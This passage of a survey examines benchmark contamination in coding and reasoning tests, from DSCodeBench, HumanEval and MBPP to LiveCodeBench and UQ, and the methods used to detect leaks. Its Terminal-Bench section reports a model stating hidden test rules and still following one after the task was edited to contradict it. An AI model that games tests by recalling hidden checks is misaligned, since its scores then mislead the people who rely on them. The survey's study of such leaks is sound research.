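In *DSCodeBench*, Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise DS-1000 for its short solutions, small number of tests and badly structured questions. Their results support the complaint about structure. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 0.5% of DS-1000, while the 14-billion-parameter version solved 32.3%. Such a large gap suggests that the smaller model had trouble with the required format as well as with data science.

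DSCodeBench has 1,000 problems made from GitHub code, with 200 tests for each problem. Its solutions average 22.5 lines, compared with 3.6 in DS-1000. GPT-4o solved 45.1% of DS-1000 and 20.2% of DSCodeBench.

The lower score is not evidence of less contamination, because the problems are longer and the tests stricter. Ouyang and colleagues converted each piece of GitHub code into a standalone function, partly because models may have trained on the original. This changes the code's form but largely keeps its logic, much like rewording a question. They did not measure whether models still recognised the converted code.

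They searched GitHub for code matching individual lines from DS-1000's solutions and from top-voted Stack Overflow answers. This method may even favour familiar material, because the code it finds is likely to resemble popular answers, which models have had the most opportunity to learn.

### HumanRankEval's argument from correlation

In *HumanRankEval*, Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024) use Stack Exchange votes to test how well a model's preferences match people's. Their test has 7,000 questions with four answers each. The questions cover 14 topics, four of which are programming topics from Stack Overflow. They write that neither of their data sources specified a licence, but every Stack Exchange post has one, so the licence information was evidently lost or overlooked between the site and the test.

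The model does not write anything. Instead, the researchers calculate how probable it finds each existing answer:

s(a) = (1 / C) × [log P(x₁ | q) + log P(x₂ | q, x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Here q is the question, x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of answer a, and C is the answer's length in characters. The model's final score is the correlation between these values and the answers' votes for each question, averaged over all questions.

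Many models have trained on Stack Exchange posts, so Gritta and colleagues considered whether this had inflated the scores. They found a correlation of 0.96 between chat models' scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between replies from two anonymous chatbots. They argue that the correlation would be lower if some models had seen the test, because those models' scores would be too high for their human ratings. They acknowledge that the correlation could stay high if contamination affected all models almost equally.

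Four invented chatbots show how much that exception matters:

| Chatbot | Human rating | Score without contamination | All inflated equally | Better chatbots inflated more | Only B inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| C | 1,050 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| D | 1,100 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with human ratings | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

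A high correlation is good evidence against the last case, in which one model has an unfair advantage. It cannot rule out the two cases before it, which are both plausible. Several of the chatbots, including Vicuna and Koala, are based on Meta's Llama models, and Stack Exchange supplied 2% of the first Llama's pretraining data. Larger models also tend to memorise more and to get better human ratings, which would lead better chatbots to gain more.

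People also copy popular answers more often, so a model may assign them a higher probability simply because its training data contains more copies. Its probabilities would then match the votes even if it hadn't learned to judge an answer's quality.

Gritta and colleagues think that fine-tuning on the same questions and answers would inflate scores more than pretraining on web pages. They point out that the chat models improved on the test after fine-tuning, although the models' documentation lists no fine-tuning on these sources. This is reasonable evidence that leaked test questions did not cause the improvement, but it does not show how much pretraining had already raised the models' scores.

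The correlation is also less reliable than it looks. It covers at most 13 models, none with more than 16 billion parameters, and depends on how the test calculates agreement with the votes. If the test used only the order of the answers, the correlation with human ratings would be 0.85. The researchers chose the other method partly because it matched those ratings better. They recommend that developers remove the test's questions from their training data. Comparing scores on questions posted before and after each model's training cutoff could measure the effect of contamination directly.

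## HumanEval and MBPP: measuring how much of a test is in the training data

Anyone with access to a model's training corpus can search it for a test's answers instead of guessing at contamination from the scores. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, suit this search because every problem comes with a reference solution. Both are easy for current models, but researchers still use them to compare base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

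### Searching for the solutions

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public corpora for the solutions to 500 MBPP problems and all 164 HumanEval problems. One corpus was the GitHub part of the Pile, a general collection. The other was Python files from The Stack, the permissively licensed GitHub code used to train the first StarCoder models.

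1. They moved a window the length of the solution through each file, one character at a time, and counted the edits needed to turn the text in the window into the solution. This gave a surface score from 0 to 100.
2. They kept the 500 closest matches for each problem, because the next step was too slow to run on everything.
3. They compared these matches with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs. It converts code into a tree that represents its structure, so names and spacing make no difference.
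4. They took the higher of the two scores, and counted a solution as seen if it reached 100. Programs that scored around 70 no longer resembled the solution.

The surface and structural comparisons catch different copies. One file in The Stack contained the solution to an MBPP problem about sums of squares, but most of it was commented out. It scored 91 for surface similarity and 0 for structural similarity. For a problem about checking whether all items in a list are different, the search found a graph function that used the same method with different names. It scored 79 for surface similarity and 93 for structural similarity.

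| Share of solutions seen | The Pile | The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |

The Stack's figures are high for a corpus that had already been filtered for both tests by string matching. Some matches are false. For example, the solution to a problem about counting positive numbers got a perfect structural score against a function that counts numbers of zero or less. The search also missed copies, because it looked for only one solution to each problem and most problems have several.

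Riddell and colleagues searched only code from GitHub and left out the Pile's Stack Exchange posts. Some of the matching files may contain code that a programmer pasted from a forum answer, but the researchers did not trace where the copies came from.

### Did the copies raise the scores?

Riddell and colleagues ranked the MBPP problems by how closely their solutions resembled the ten nearest matches in The Stack. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus, solved 72% of the problems in the most similar tenth and 22% of those in the least similar tenth.

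Memorisation is only one possible reason for this gap. Programmers write some functions over and over because they are simple and useful, and a model would probably do well on those functions even if its training data did not include the test's version.

Riddell and colleagues checked whether the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in The Stack were simply easy. They used CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which had a perfect match for only two of those problems. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 problems and about 22% of the other 396, while StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. This is good evidence that the copies helped StarCoderBase on MBPP.

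The same check does not work for HumanEval, because the two corpora overlap much more. Of the 31 problems with a perfect match in The Stack, 16 also had one in the Pile, so about half were in CodeGen-NL's training data too. Each model did far better on the problems copied in its own training data, but that could be because of the copies, because those problems were easier, or both.

A model can fail a problem even when its training data contains the solution. One MBPP problem is to find "the closest smaller number than n", and the solution is n − 1. StarCoderBase got it wrong although its training data contained at least ten similar programs. Code that short appears in many places for many purposes, so training on it would do little to help the model connect it with that question.

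### How much contamination inflates a score

Suppose a model has seen a share c of a test's problems, and its accuracy is a on those and b on the others. Its overall score is:

score = c × a + (1 − c) × b = b + c(a − b)

If the model would have had accuracy b on every problem without the copies, contamination has raised the score by c(a − b). For StarCoderBase on MBPP, c is 0.208, a is 71.2 and b is 33.8:

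0.208 × (71.2 − 33.8) = 7.8 points

The model's reported score was 41.6%, so its score without contamination would be 33.8%.

The assumption about b matters a great deal. The results for CodeGen-NL suggest that the 104 copied problems were harder than the rest. If they were harder for StarCoderBase by the same proportion, it would have solved only about 18% of them without copies in its training data.

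| Accuracy on the copied problems if the model had not seen them | Inflation |
|---|---|
| 18%, if they are harder | 11.1 points |
| 33.8%, if they are like the rest | 7.8 points |
| 50%, if they are easier | 4.4 points |

The formula also limits the gain to c, which a model would reach only by going from solving none of the copied problems to solving all of them. Perfect matches in the Pile could therefore add at most 3.6 points to an MBPP score.

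Contamination can distort comparisons between models trained on different corpora. StarCoderBase led Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, by 23.8 points on MBPP. The lead fell to 13.9 points after Riddell and colleagues removed, for each model, the problems with a match above 80 in its training data. The second figure is rough because the models were no longer tested on the same problems, and some of the removed problems only resembled training code.

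### Reworded copies

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which Ai2 publishes in full, for test problems that had been reworded or solved in another way. They call training on such copies soft contamination.

They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data. They used an existing model to turn each passage and test problem into a vector, then searched for the passages closest in meaning to each problem. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether the closest passages were copies, and a stronger Gemini model to check the ones it labelled as copies. Under their broad definition, a passage counted if it set the same task, set a more general task that included it, or supplied the idea needed to solve it. For example, one match for an MBPP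 problem about flattening a nested list was a function that did the same job by a different method.

By this definition, every MBPP problem had at least one copy, as did 75.9% of the problems from a Codeforces test. A manual check of 190 pairs suggested that the judge had more false negatives than false positives. The figures cover whole datasets and do not show how many copies came from forum posts.

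With such a broad definition, the 100% result for MBPP partly reflects how basic the test is, which makes it less alarming. Flattening a list, for example, is a standard exercise that any corpus suited to teaching Python would probably include.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried the decontamination filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Ai2 had described for their own models, along with several standard methods. All of them together removed only 0.57% of the MBPP copies and 10.87% of the Codeforces copies.

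To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split MBPP in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half.

| Fine-tuning material | MBPP problems with copies | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that were not copies | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, as expected from memorisation. Reworded copies helped about equally with both halves of MBPP, and also with HumanEval. This looks more like the effect of ordinary practice in writing short Python functions than of a leaked test. But the gain on the other MBPP problems was only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

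The results for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, fit the title's claim of shallow generalisation much better. Training on copies of half the mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, but not on a different detective test. Even this comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective test.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples were copies of any given MBPP problem, and mixed reworded murder mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. For all three models they tested, accuracy on mysteries with no copies in that data ended up 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, the difference appeared only late in training, partly because the clean model got worse. The experiment does not show how much natural contamination adds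 to either score, because the rate came from MBPP and few corpora contain that many copies of a murder mystery.

Reworded copies also make it harder to estimate inflation with the formula. If every problem has a copy, c is 1 and there are no unseen problems for measuring b. If copies of some problems make the others easier, b is already inflated, and c(a − b) underestimates the inflation.

### Detecting leaks from a model's behaviour

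Outsiders without access to the training data have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) compared five detection methods. One had the model complete a test item from its opening words, and another had it pick the original item from versions reworded with synonyms. A third checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a test in its published order than in a shuffled one. A model that has never seen the test file should not favour the published order.

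The methods rarely agreed, and the strongest correlation between any two was 0.32. Samuel and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on known shares of six tests, with the answers rewritten as step-by-step solutions. None of the methods tracked how much of each test the model had seen. The researchers ran some methods on very few examples, which may have made the results worse.

Two methods from 2026 are designed for code. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SrDetection*, compare a program with up to ten versions of it that do the same thing. An AI model renames the functions and variables and replaces the example inputs. The detector then calculates each version's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts its n tokens:

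perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)])

If the original has the lowest perplexity, the detector reports a leak. In one example about loading ships, the original had a perplexity of 1.71, and the ten variants ranged from 2.03 to 2.76. When the model's probabilities are not available, the detector gives the model the start of each version and checks how closely the model reproduces the rest.

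Li and colleagues tested this by continuing to pretrain two models on half of a set of programming problems, mixed with general text. A random guess about whether a model had seen a given problem would be right about half the time.

| Passes through the leaked problems | Accuracy using probabilities | Accuracy using only outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70–75% | 52–55% |
| 3 | 82–89% | 63–66% |
| 5 | 84–91% | 79–82% |

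After one pass, the version that uses only outputs was barely better than guessing. The results with probabilities are also too favourable, because Li and colleagues discarded every problem whose original version already had the lowest perplexity before the experiment. They meant to exclude earlier leaks, but they also removed the clean problems most likely to cause false alarms. People tend to choose natural names, so a renamed program can be harder to predict even for a model that never saw the original.

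The detector flagged 58% of BigCodeBench, a coding test, for the smallest StarCoder 2 model, which came out several months before the test did. False alarms would explain this. The detector found little leakage for MBPP in most models, even though Riddell and colleagues had found a fifth of the solutions in The Stack. It tests for familiarity with exact wording, and a model trained on many forms of a simple exercise may handle the renamed versions just as easily.

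Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, train a classifier instead. They fine-tune a stand-in model on part of a test, so they know which problems it was trained on. The classifier learns to distinguish the model's answers to those problems from its other answers, using signs such as similarity to the reference solution, perplexity and whether the code passes its tests. They then apply the classifier to the suspected model.

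With simulated leaks, the average AUC was 0.89 to 0.95. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen leaked problem gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. These were easy conditions, because the suspect model had been trained on the leaked problems ten times and the stand-in was the same kind of model. With a different kind of stand-in, AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.87.

A real leak was harder to detect. Earlier researchers had confirmed that the training data of a StarCoder model contained 108 problems from the APPS test. The model solved these 4.9 times as often as other problems. Zhao and colleagues mixed them with 108 problems that had no confirmed leak. Their classifier found 65% to 69% of the leaked problems, and 59% to 64% of all the problems it flagged were leaked ones.

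Those alarms would be much less reliable on a test with few leaks. The figures imply that the classifier also flags about 40% of the problems without a confirmed leak. On a test with 50 leaked problems and 950 clean ones, it would catch about 34 of the leaked problems and raise about 390 false alarms, so 8% of its alarms would be right. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the unconfirmed problems could have leaked too. Such a detector can help decide which problems to investigate, but it is too inaccurate to show that a particular problem was in the training data.

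### Models that recite the test

If a model writes out long passages of a test that were not in its prompt, that is much stronger evidence that the test was in its training data than low perplexity is. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four base models a few solved examples and a test problem, and let them continue writing after they had answered. Base models often go on to make up another question in the same format, but some of these models wrote out other problems from the same test.

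For HumanEval, Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced its full description and reference solution. They ignored differences in spacing and capital letters, but a correct solution with one renamed variable did not count as a match. They then recalculated each score with every leaked problem marked wrong.

| Base model | Company | HumanEval problems recited | Original score | Score with leaked problems marked wrong |
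|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% |

ERNIE reproduced far less of MBPP (9.2%), and the other three models reproduced almost none of it. A model may have been trained on a problem even if it does not reproduce it.

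The order of the recited problems helps identify where they came from. After answering HumanEval problem 66, ERNIE wrote out problems 67, 68, 69 and 70, including the misspelling "examble" from the original file. The chance of picking those four in that order at random from the other problems is less than one in 600 million.

Forum posts are unlikely to teach a model this sequence. Someone who asks about problem 67 usually states the question in their own words, gets several different solutions and has no reason to include problem 68 after it. A model trained on many such posts could learn to solve every problem without learning which one comes next. The test file has all 164 problems in order, each with exactly one solution. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model probably trained on the test set directly.

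Baidu may not have put it there on purpose, because HumanEval is public and a crawler can collect a complete copy from someone else's repository. Test data can also get into fine-tuning data by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 problems. Counting those as wrong limited its adjusted score to 3.7%, which it reached by solving all six of the others, so the score is not an estimate of its ability. The inflation formula gives the opposite result, no inflation at all, because ERNIE's scores on the recited problems (a) and on the others (b) are both 100%, which makes c(a − b) zero. Six problems are far too few to measure b, and neither calculation can show how many of the 158 the model could have solved by itself.

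The adjusted score also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval and more thorough tests, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the matching solution, so its adjusted score was 78.7%. If reproducing the question alone counted as a leak, the adjusted score would be 1.2%.

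Averaged over 20 tests in various subjects, ERNIE's score fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points, and about a third of that loss was a false sign of contamination from WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by a word. A model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it before.

Qin and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned models on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing software tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. As with the altered questions in DS-1000, the changes may have made some tasks harder. The researchers interpret the drops as a sign that developers tuned their models to familiar tasks, which can happen without test answers in the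 training data.

They found more specific signs of a leak in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on Terminal-Bench, a test in which an agent works at a computer's command line. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the permitted range of notes for all four voices. The hidden tests check those ranges, but the task does not mention them. Standard ranges appear in music textbooks, so the model could have guessed them. Across 63 tasks, an automatic judge found that the model stated at least one such hidden rule in nine, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. In an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as guessing.

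## Codeforces and UQ: tests that rely on dates and unanswered questions

Testers can avoid much of the work of detecting leaks by choosing problems that had no public answer when developers collected a model's training data. Programming contests supply new problems with exact publication dates, and Stack Exchange has questions that have gone unanswered for years.

### How contest problems leak

During a Codeforces contest, the problems are new and nobody has published a solution. Once it ends, the site publishes the contestants' programs and the test cases. The organisers usually post an explanation of each problem, contestants compare methods in the comments, and some upload their solutions to GitHub. A crawler that visits a few days later can collect the problems and many correct solutions.

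Some models can recognise Codeforces problems by number. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo what problem 443-A was about. It gave the title, "Anton and Letters", and described the task.

Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that usually require a program to solve, keeps its answers private. But each answer is usually a single number, so anyone who posts that number on GitHub reveals the full answer.

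### Success before and after the training cutoff

In March 2023, the researcher Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, using thousands of problems and five models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Davinci-002, Google's code-bison and Meta's Code Llama. The figures below are from the paper's first version, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, and cover GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both have a training cutoff of September 2021.

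For each Codeforces problem, the model wrote one program, and the researchers recorded the share of test cases it passed. For Project Euler, the model had to give the answer directly, without running any code. The researchers also counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem's name or number. They then fitted this equation, with separate coefficients for problems from before and after the cutoff:

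log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × log(GitHub mentions)

Here p is the probability of passing a test case, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. Difficulty is the site's rating. The table shows the factor by which the odds multiply when the logarithm of GitHub mentions rises by one, so a factor of 1 means no relationship.

| Site | Problems before and after the cutoff | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5-Turbo before | GPT-3.5-Turbo after |
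|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 6,738 and 1,378 | 1.045 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| Project Euler | 765 and 72 | 1.478 | none solved | 1.277 (not significant) | none solved |

The number of mentions has a small effect on GPT-4's pass rate on Codeforces. If the logarithm is natural, 100 times as many mentions would raise the rate from 50% to about 55%. On Project Euler, the same increase would raise it from 10% to about 40%.

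The study's best evidence of contamination is that the relationship between the number of posted solutions and GPT-4's success disappeared on problems released after the cutoff. People may post more solutions to problems that are easy in ways the difficulty rating misses, but that should produce the same relationship after the cutoff.

The Codeforces result is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 before the cutoff is narrow (1.039 to 1.051) because the regression counts every test case as a separate trial. A faulty program often fails many tests of the same problem, so the real uncertainty is probably much larger. The models were also no better at naming problems from their numbers when those problems had more GitHub mentions, although memorisation might be expected to help with that too.

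The Project Euler result is easier to interpret, because a model that correctly answers a puzzle requiring a program without running one has most likely memorised the answer. *MathArena* (2025), a newer test, avoids this problem by letting models run code up to 20 times on each Project Euler puzzle, so they have a realistic way to solve it.

### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to problems from three competition sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each labelled with the date of its contest. Testers score a model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not disclosed the cutoff. To compare two models fairly, they use the later of the models' dates.

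The June 2024 version had 511 problems, only nine of them from Codeforces, where most problems were too hard for the models of the time. The 2025 version had 612 problems. The researchers left out problems with several correct answers, because a simple comparison of outputs would mark some correct programs wrong.

Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their cutoff or release. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek showed the clearest drop, from about 60% on problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o's score also fell after its cutoff in late 2023. Mistral's Codestral fell from 36.5% to 28.3% on problems published since February 2024. If the 36.5% covers all 511 problems and they are spread evenly over time, this drop is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

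LiveCodeBench also showed that models that did well on HumanEval did not always do well on other problems. A small DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many of the models with such gaps were fine-tuned versions of open models, possibly because their fine-tuning data consisted largely of short exercises like HumanEval's.

LiveCodeBench has since stopped adding new problems. In July 2026, its latest release was still version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. If a model's training cutoff is after April 2025, LiveCodeBench's own rule leaves no problems to score it on. Developers can still report results on problems from a fixed period, as Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* does for August 2024 to May 2025.

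Vals AI no longer adds new models to *LiveCodeBench* (2026) because scores have reached a ceiling. Claude Fable 5.1 led on 1 September 2026 with 90.52%. Current models program far better than those of 2024, so a score this high need not come from memorisation, but results on the old problems cannot distinguish memorisation from skill. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a harder test, continues the approach with regularly updated problems from Codeforces and two major international contests.

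### Other reasons for a fall after the cutoff

A model can do worse on newer problems without having memorised the old ones. Different comparisons help rule out different explanations:

| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The newer problems are harder | models with different cutoffs on the same problems | GPT-4 Turbo, with a cutoff before the first problem, had no sharp fall when DeepSeek did |
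| All contest problems changed at the same time | the same model on another site | scores fell on LeetCode but were fairly steady on AtCoder |
| People would also find the newer problems harder | problems with similar difficulty ratings | in the Codeforces study, GitHub mentions stopped mattering even after allowing for difficulty |
| The stated cutoff is wrong | scores month by month | DeepSeek's fall coincided with its release |

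The first comparison is the most useful because a change in the problems should affect both models. It works less well if one model fails nearly every problem.

Difficulty ratings can miss changes that affect a model's performance. Roberts and colleagues found that the typical length of the example inputs in Codeforces problems rose from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 afterwards. Longer inputs may make a problem harder for a model even if it is no harder for a person.

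*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares programming languages instead. In Java, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the problems from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the newer ones. In Scala, its success rate was 35.8% before the cutoff and 21.6% after it. It remained low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code. This pattern suggests contamination, because harder problems would be expected to lower the rate in all four languages. The evidence is only moderate, though, since rates that are already low have less room to fall.

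An inexact training cutoff usually hides contamination rather than creating a false sign of it. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after September 2021. If that data included some of the supposedly new problems, the model would score too high on them, and the drop in its score after the cutoff would be too small.

A steady score is also ambiguous, because the model may have seen none of the problems or all of them. Even a new problem can closely resemble an old one, so its date rules out training on the problem itself but not on similar ones.

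### Frequent updates and web search

Date splits become less useful when companies update their models often. LiveCodeBench collected about 44 problems a month up to version 6. If a company extends its training data every two months, a tester has at most about 88 new problems before the next update. A score near 50% on 88 problems has a standard error of about five percentage points, too large to distinguish models of similar ability. A tester also has to record the exact model version, because a company can update a model without changing its name.

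A model with web access can look up a solution during the test, whatever its training cutoff. To prevent this, testers can turn off web access or run the test before the contest ends and the solutions become public. If they blocked only the competition site, the model could still find copies on other sites.

Testers can also keep the problems off the public internet. Xu and colleagues built BugT, a test of finding faults in code, from programs that students had submitted on a university's internal network. Their claim that this completely eliminates leaks is too strong, because students sometimes copy code from public sites. The researchers have also published BugT, so later models can train on it.

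### How UQ chose its questions

UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions", uses questions that nobody has answered instead of relying on dates, so a model cannot have memorised an accepted answer to them. Nie and colleagues released it in August 2025 with 500 questions from Stack Exchange.

| Stage | Questions left | From technology sites | From science sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered questions on 80 sites | about 3 million | – | – |
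| After fixed rules | 33,916 | 8,994 | 21,344 |
| After a filter using AI models | 7,685 | 152 | 6,167 |
| After human review | 500 | 52 | 395 |

The fixed rules required a question to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and be among the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. The question also needed a minimum number of views and votes, which varied by site. The rules excluded questions with images and those with "why" in the title, because the answers to "why" questions are often matters of opinion.

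GPT-4o then tried to answer each remaining question. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also estimated how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be correct and how likely an expert was to find a solution. Questions passed if the first estimate averaged no more than 40% and the second no more than 70%.

This filter kept 29% of the science questions but fewer than 2% of those from technology sites. Nie and colleagues don't explain the difference, but many unanswered programming questions may be easy, unclear or tied to one person's computer. The resulting test is mainly mathematics, with 308 questions from the network's two general mathematics sites and only 21 from Stack Overflow.

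People reviewed the questions in the last stage, although for several large sites the researchers mostly took those with the most votes. One of the 500 questions is whether a plane can be coloured in two colours so that every circle of a given size contains equal areas of both. Another is a request for the title of a half-remembered story about an assassin from a prison planet.

The selection makes low scores likely for some models. GPT-4o's 0% partly reflects a filter that removed questions it seemed able to answer.

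### Checking answers without an answer key

Unanswered questions have no answer key, so UQ uses AI models to screen the answers before people check them. The standard version uses OpenAI's o3 in three stages:

1. It guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

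The model repeats each check three times, and a single negative verdict is enough to reject the answer.

To measure how often this screening fails, Nie and colleagues tried it on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They report percentages, which imply these counts for roughly 500 answers, of which about 65 were correct:

| Method | Answers approved | Correct answers among them | Correct answers rejected |
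|---|---|---|---|
| One simple question to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 445 | 59 | 6 |
| The standard o3 version | 71 | 22 | 42 |
| Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must approve | 40 | 16 | 49 |

Only 31% of the answers the standard version approved were correct, and it rejected about two thirds of the correct answers. Its overall accuracy was 82%, but rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate, because only about 13% of the answers were correct. The screening is still useful for saving people time, since an approved answer was more than twice as likely to be correct as one picked at random.

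Using a model to check answers is much less useful for ranking models. Simple versions were too generous to answers from models made by the same company as the checker, and four different models came first depending on which model did the checking. UQ therefore ranks models by the number of answers that people have confirmed.

### How many questions have models solved?

By 22 September 2025, people had confirmed correct answers to ten questions. Six were about mathematics, and the other four came from the sites for physics, statistics, old computers and general programming.

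| Model | Answers that passed the screening | Answers people checked | Confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least one answer passed the screening for each of 144 questions, and people had checked answers to 91 of these. The share of correct answers may be higher among the unchecked questions, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right. A common error was citing references that did not exist. The screening models often missed this because they could not search the web.

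People solved two more questions, one during the researchers' own analysis and one on Stack Exchange.

The most recent count, from June 2026, was still ten. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* lists nine models, including GPT-5. Of GPT-5's answers, 88 passed the screening, but none had been confirmed. If they were right as often as the answers people had checked earlier, about ten of the 88 would be correct.

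The total for December 2026 is therefore unknown. The figure of ten is a poor measure of what current models can do, because the list includes no models released in 2026 and progress depends on experts volunteering to check answers.

### Credit for the people who asked

Nie and colleagues concluded that they could use the questions without special permission as long as they followed CC BY-SA. They name the Stack Exchange site, link to the original post, mark any edits or cuts, and state that they follow the licence. This preserves far more of a post's provenance than StarCoder 2's training text did.

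UQ's list does not include the asker's name, which Stack Overflow's attribution rules require. A link to the post leads readers to the name, and version 4.0 of the licence allows credit through a link where that is reasonable. But some of UQ's questions date from before 2018, so they fall under older versions with different wording. The researchers do thank by name many people who checked answers to their own questions.

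Returning a solution to the person who asked is harder. When Nie and colleagues wrote the paper, Stack Overflow, Mathematics, and Science Fiction & Fantasy banned AI-generated answers, and MathOverflow was likely to delete AI-generated mathematics. Those four sites supplied more than 70% of UQ's questions. A model could therefore solve a question while its original page still showed no answer.

### Unanswered on the site or unanswered anywhere

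A question with no answer on Stack Exchange may have one elsewhere. Someone could have solved it in a research paper without knowing about the post, or identified the assassin story on Reddit. The answer could also be in a comment below the question. UQ's rules count only formal answers, and its AI filter used the title, question and site but not the comments.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unanswered because few people tried, and that a model with web search could solve these quickly. They chose questions with many votes partly to reduce this risk. Votes are a reasonable sign of interest, but a question asking for the title of a story could get many votes without being seen by anyone who has read the story.

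A model that answers a question by finding an existing proof has helped the person who asked, but it has not discovered anything new. If the proof was in its training data, even the apparent reasoning could be recall. The date-based tests and the memorisation study of Stack Overflow answers have the same limitation, since the contents of an excluded page may still appear elsewhere in the training data. To claim a new result, someone would need to search the literature as well as check the answer.

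UQ's website is also a new source of leaks. It publishes the models' attempts, so a later model can train on a confirmed solution or on a wrong one that nobody has flagged. Nie and colleagues suggested replacing the dataset once people had confirmed solutions to at least 20% of the questions, but they had no update planned.

### The supply of new questions

Both methods need a steady supply of problems written by people. UQ has about 7,000 candidates left from its first collection, but only about 100 are from technology sites. New questions become eligible only after two years, and only if they attract enough readers and votes. That will be difficult on Stack Overflow, where the number of new questions has fallen by more than 99% since 2014.

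Contests are less vulnerable than forums because organisers write new problems for every round, while forums rely on users to post questions when they get stuck. But somebody still has to collect the contest problems, check the tests and publish updates before the next models come out. Although LiveCodeBench draws on three competition sites, its latest release includes problems only up to April 2025.

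## SWE-bench: a test made from GitHub issue threads

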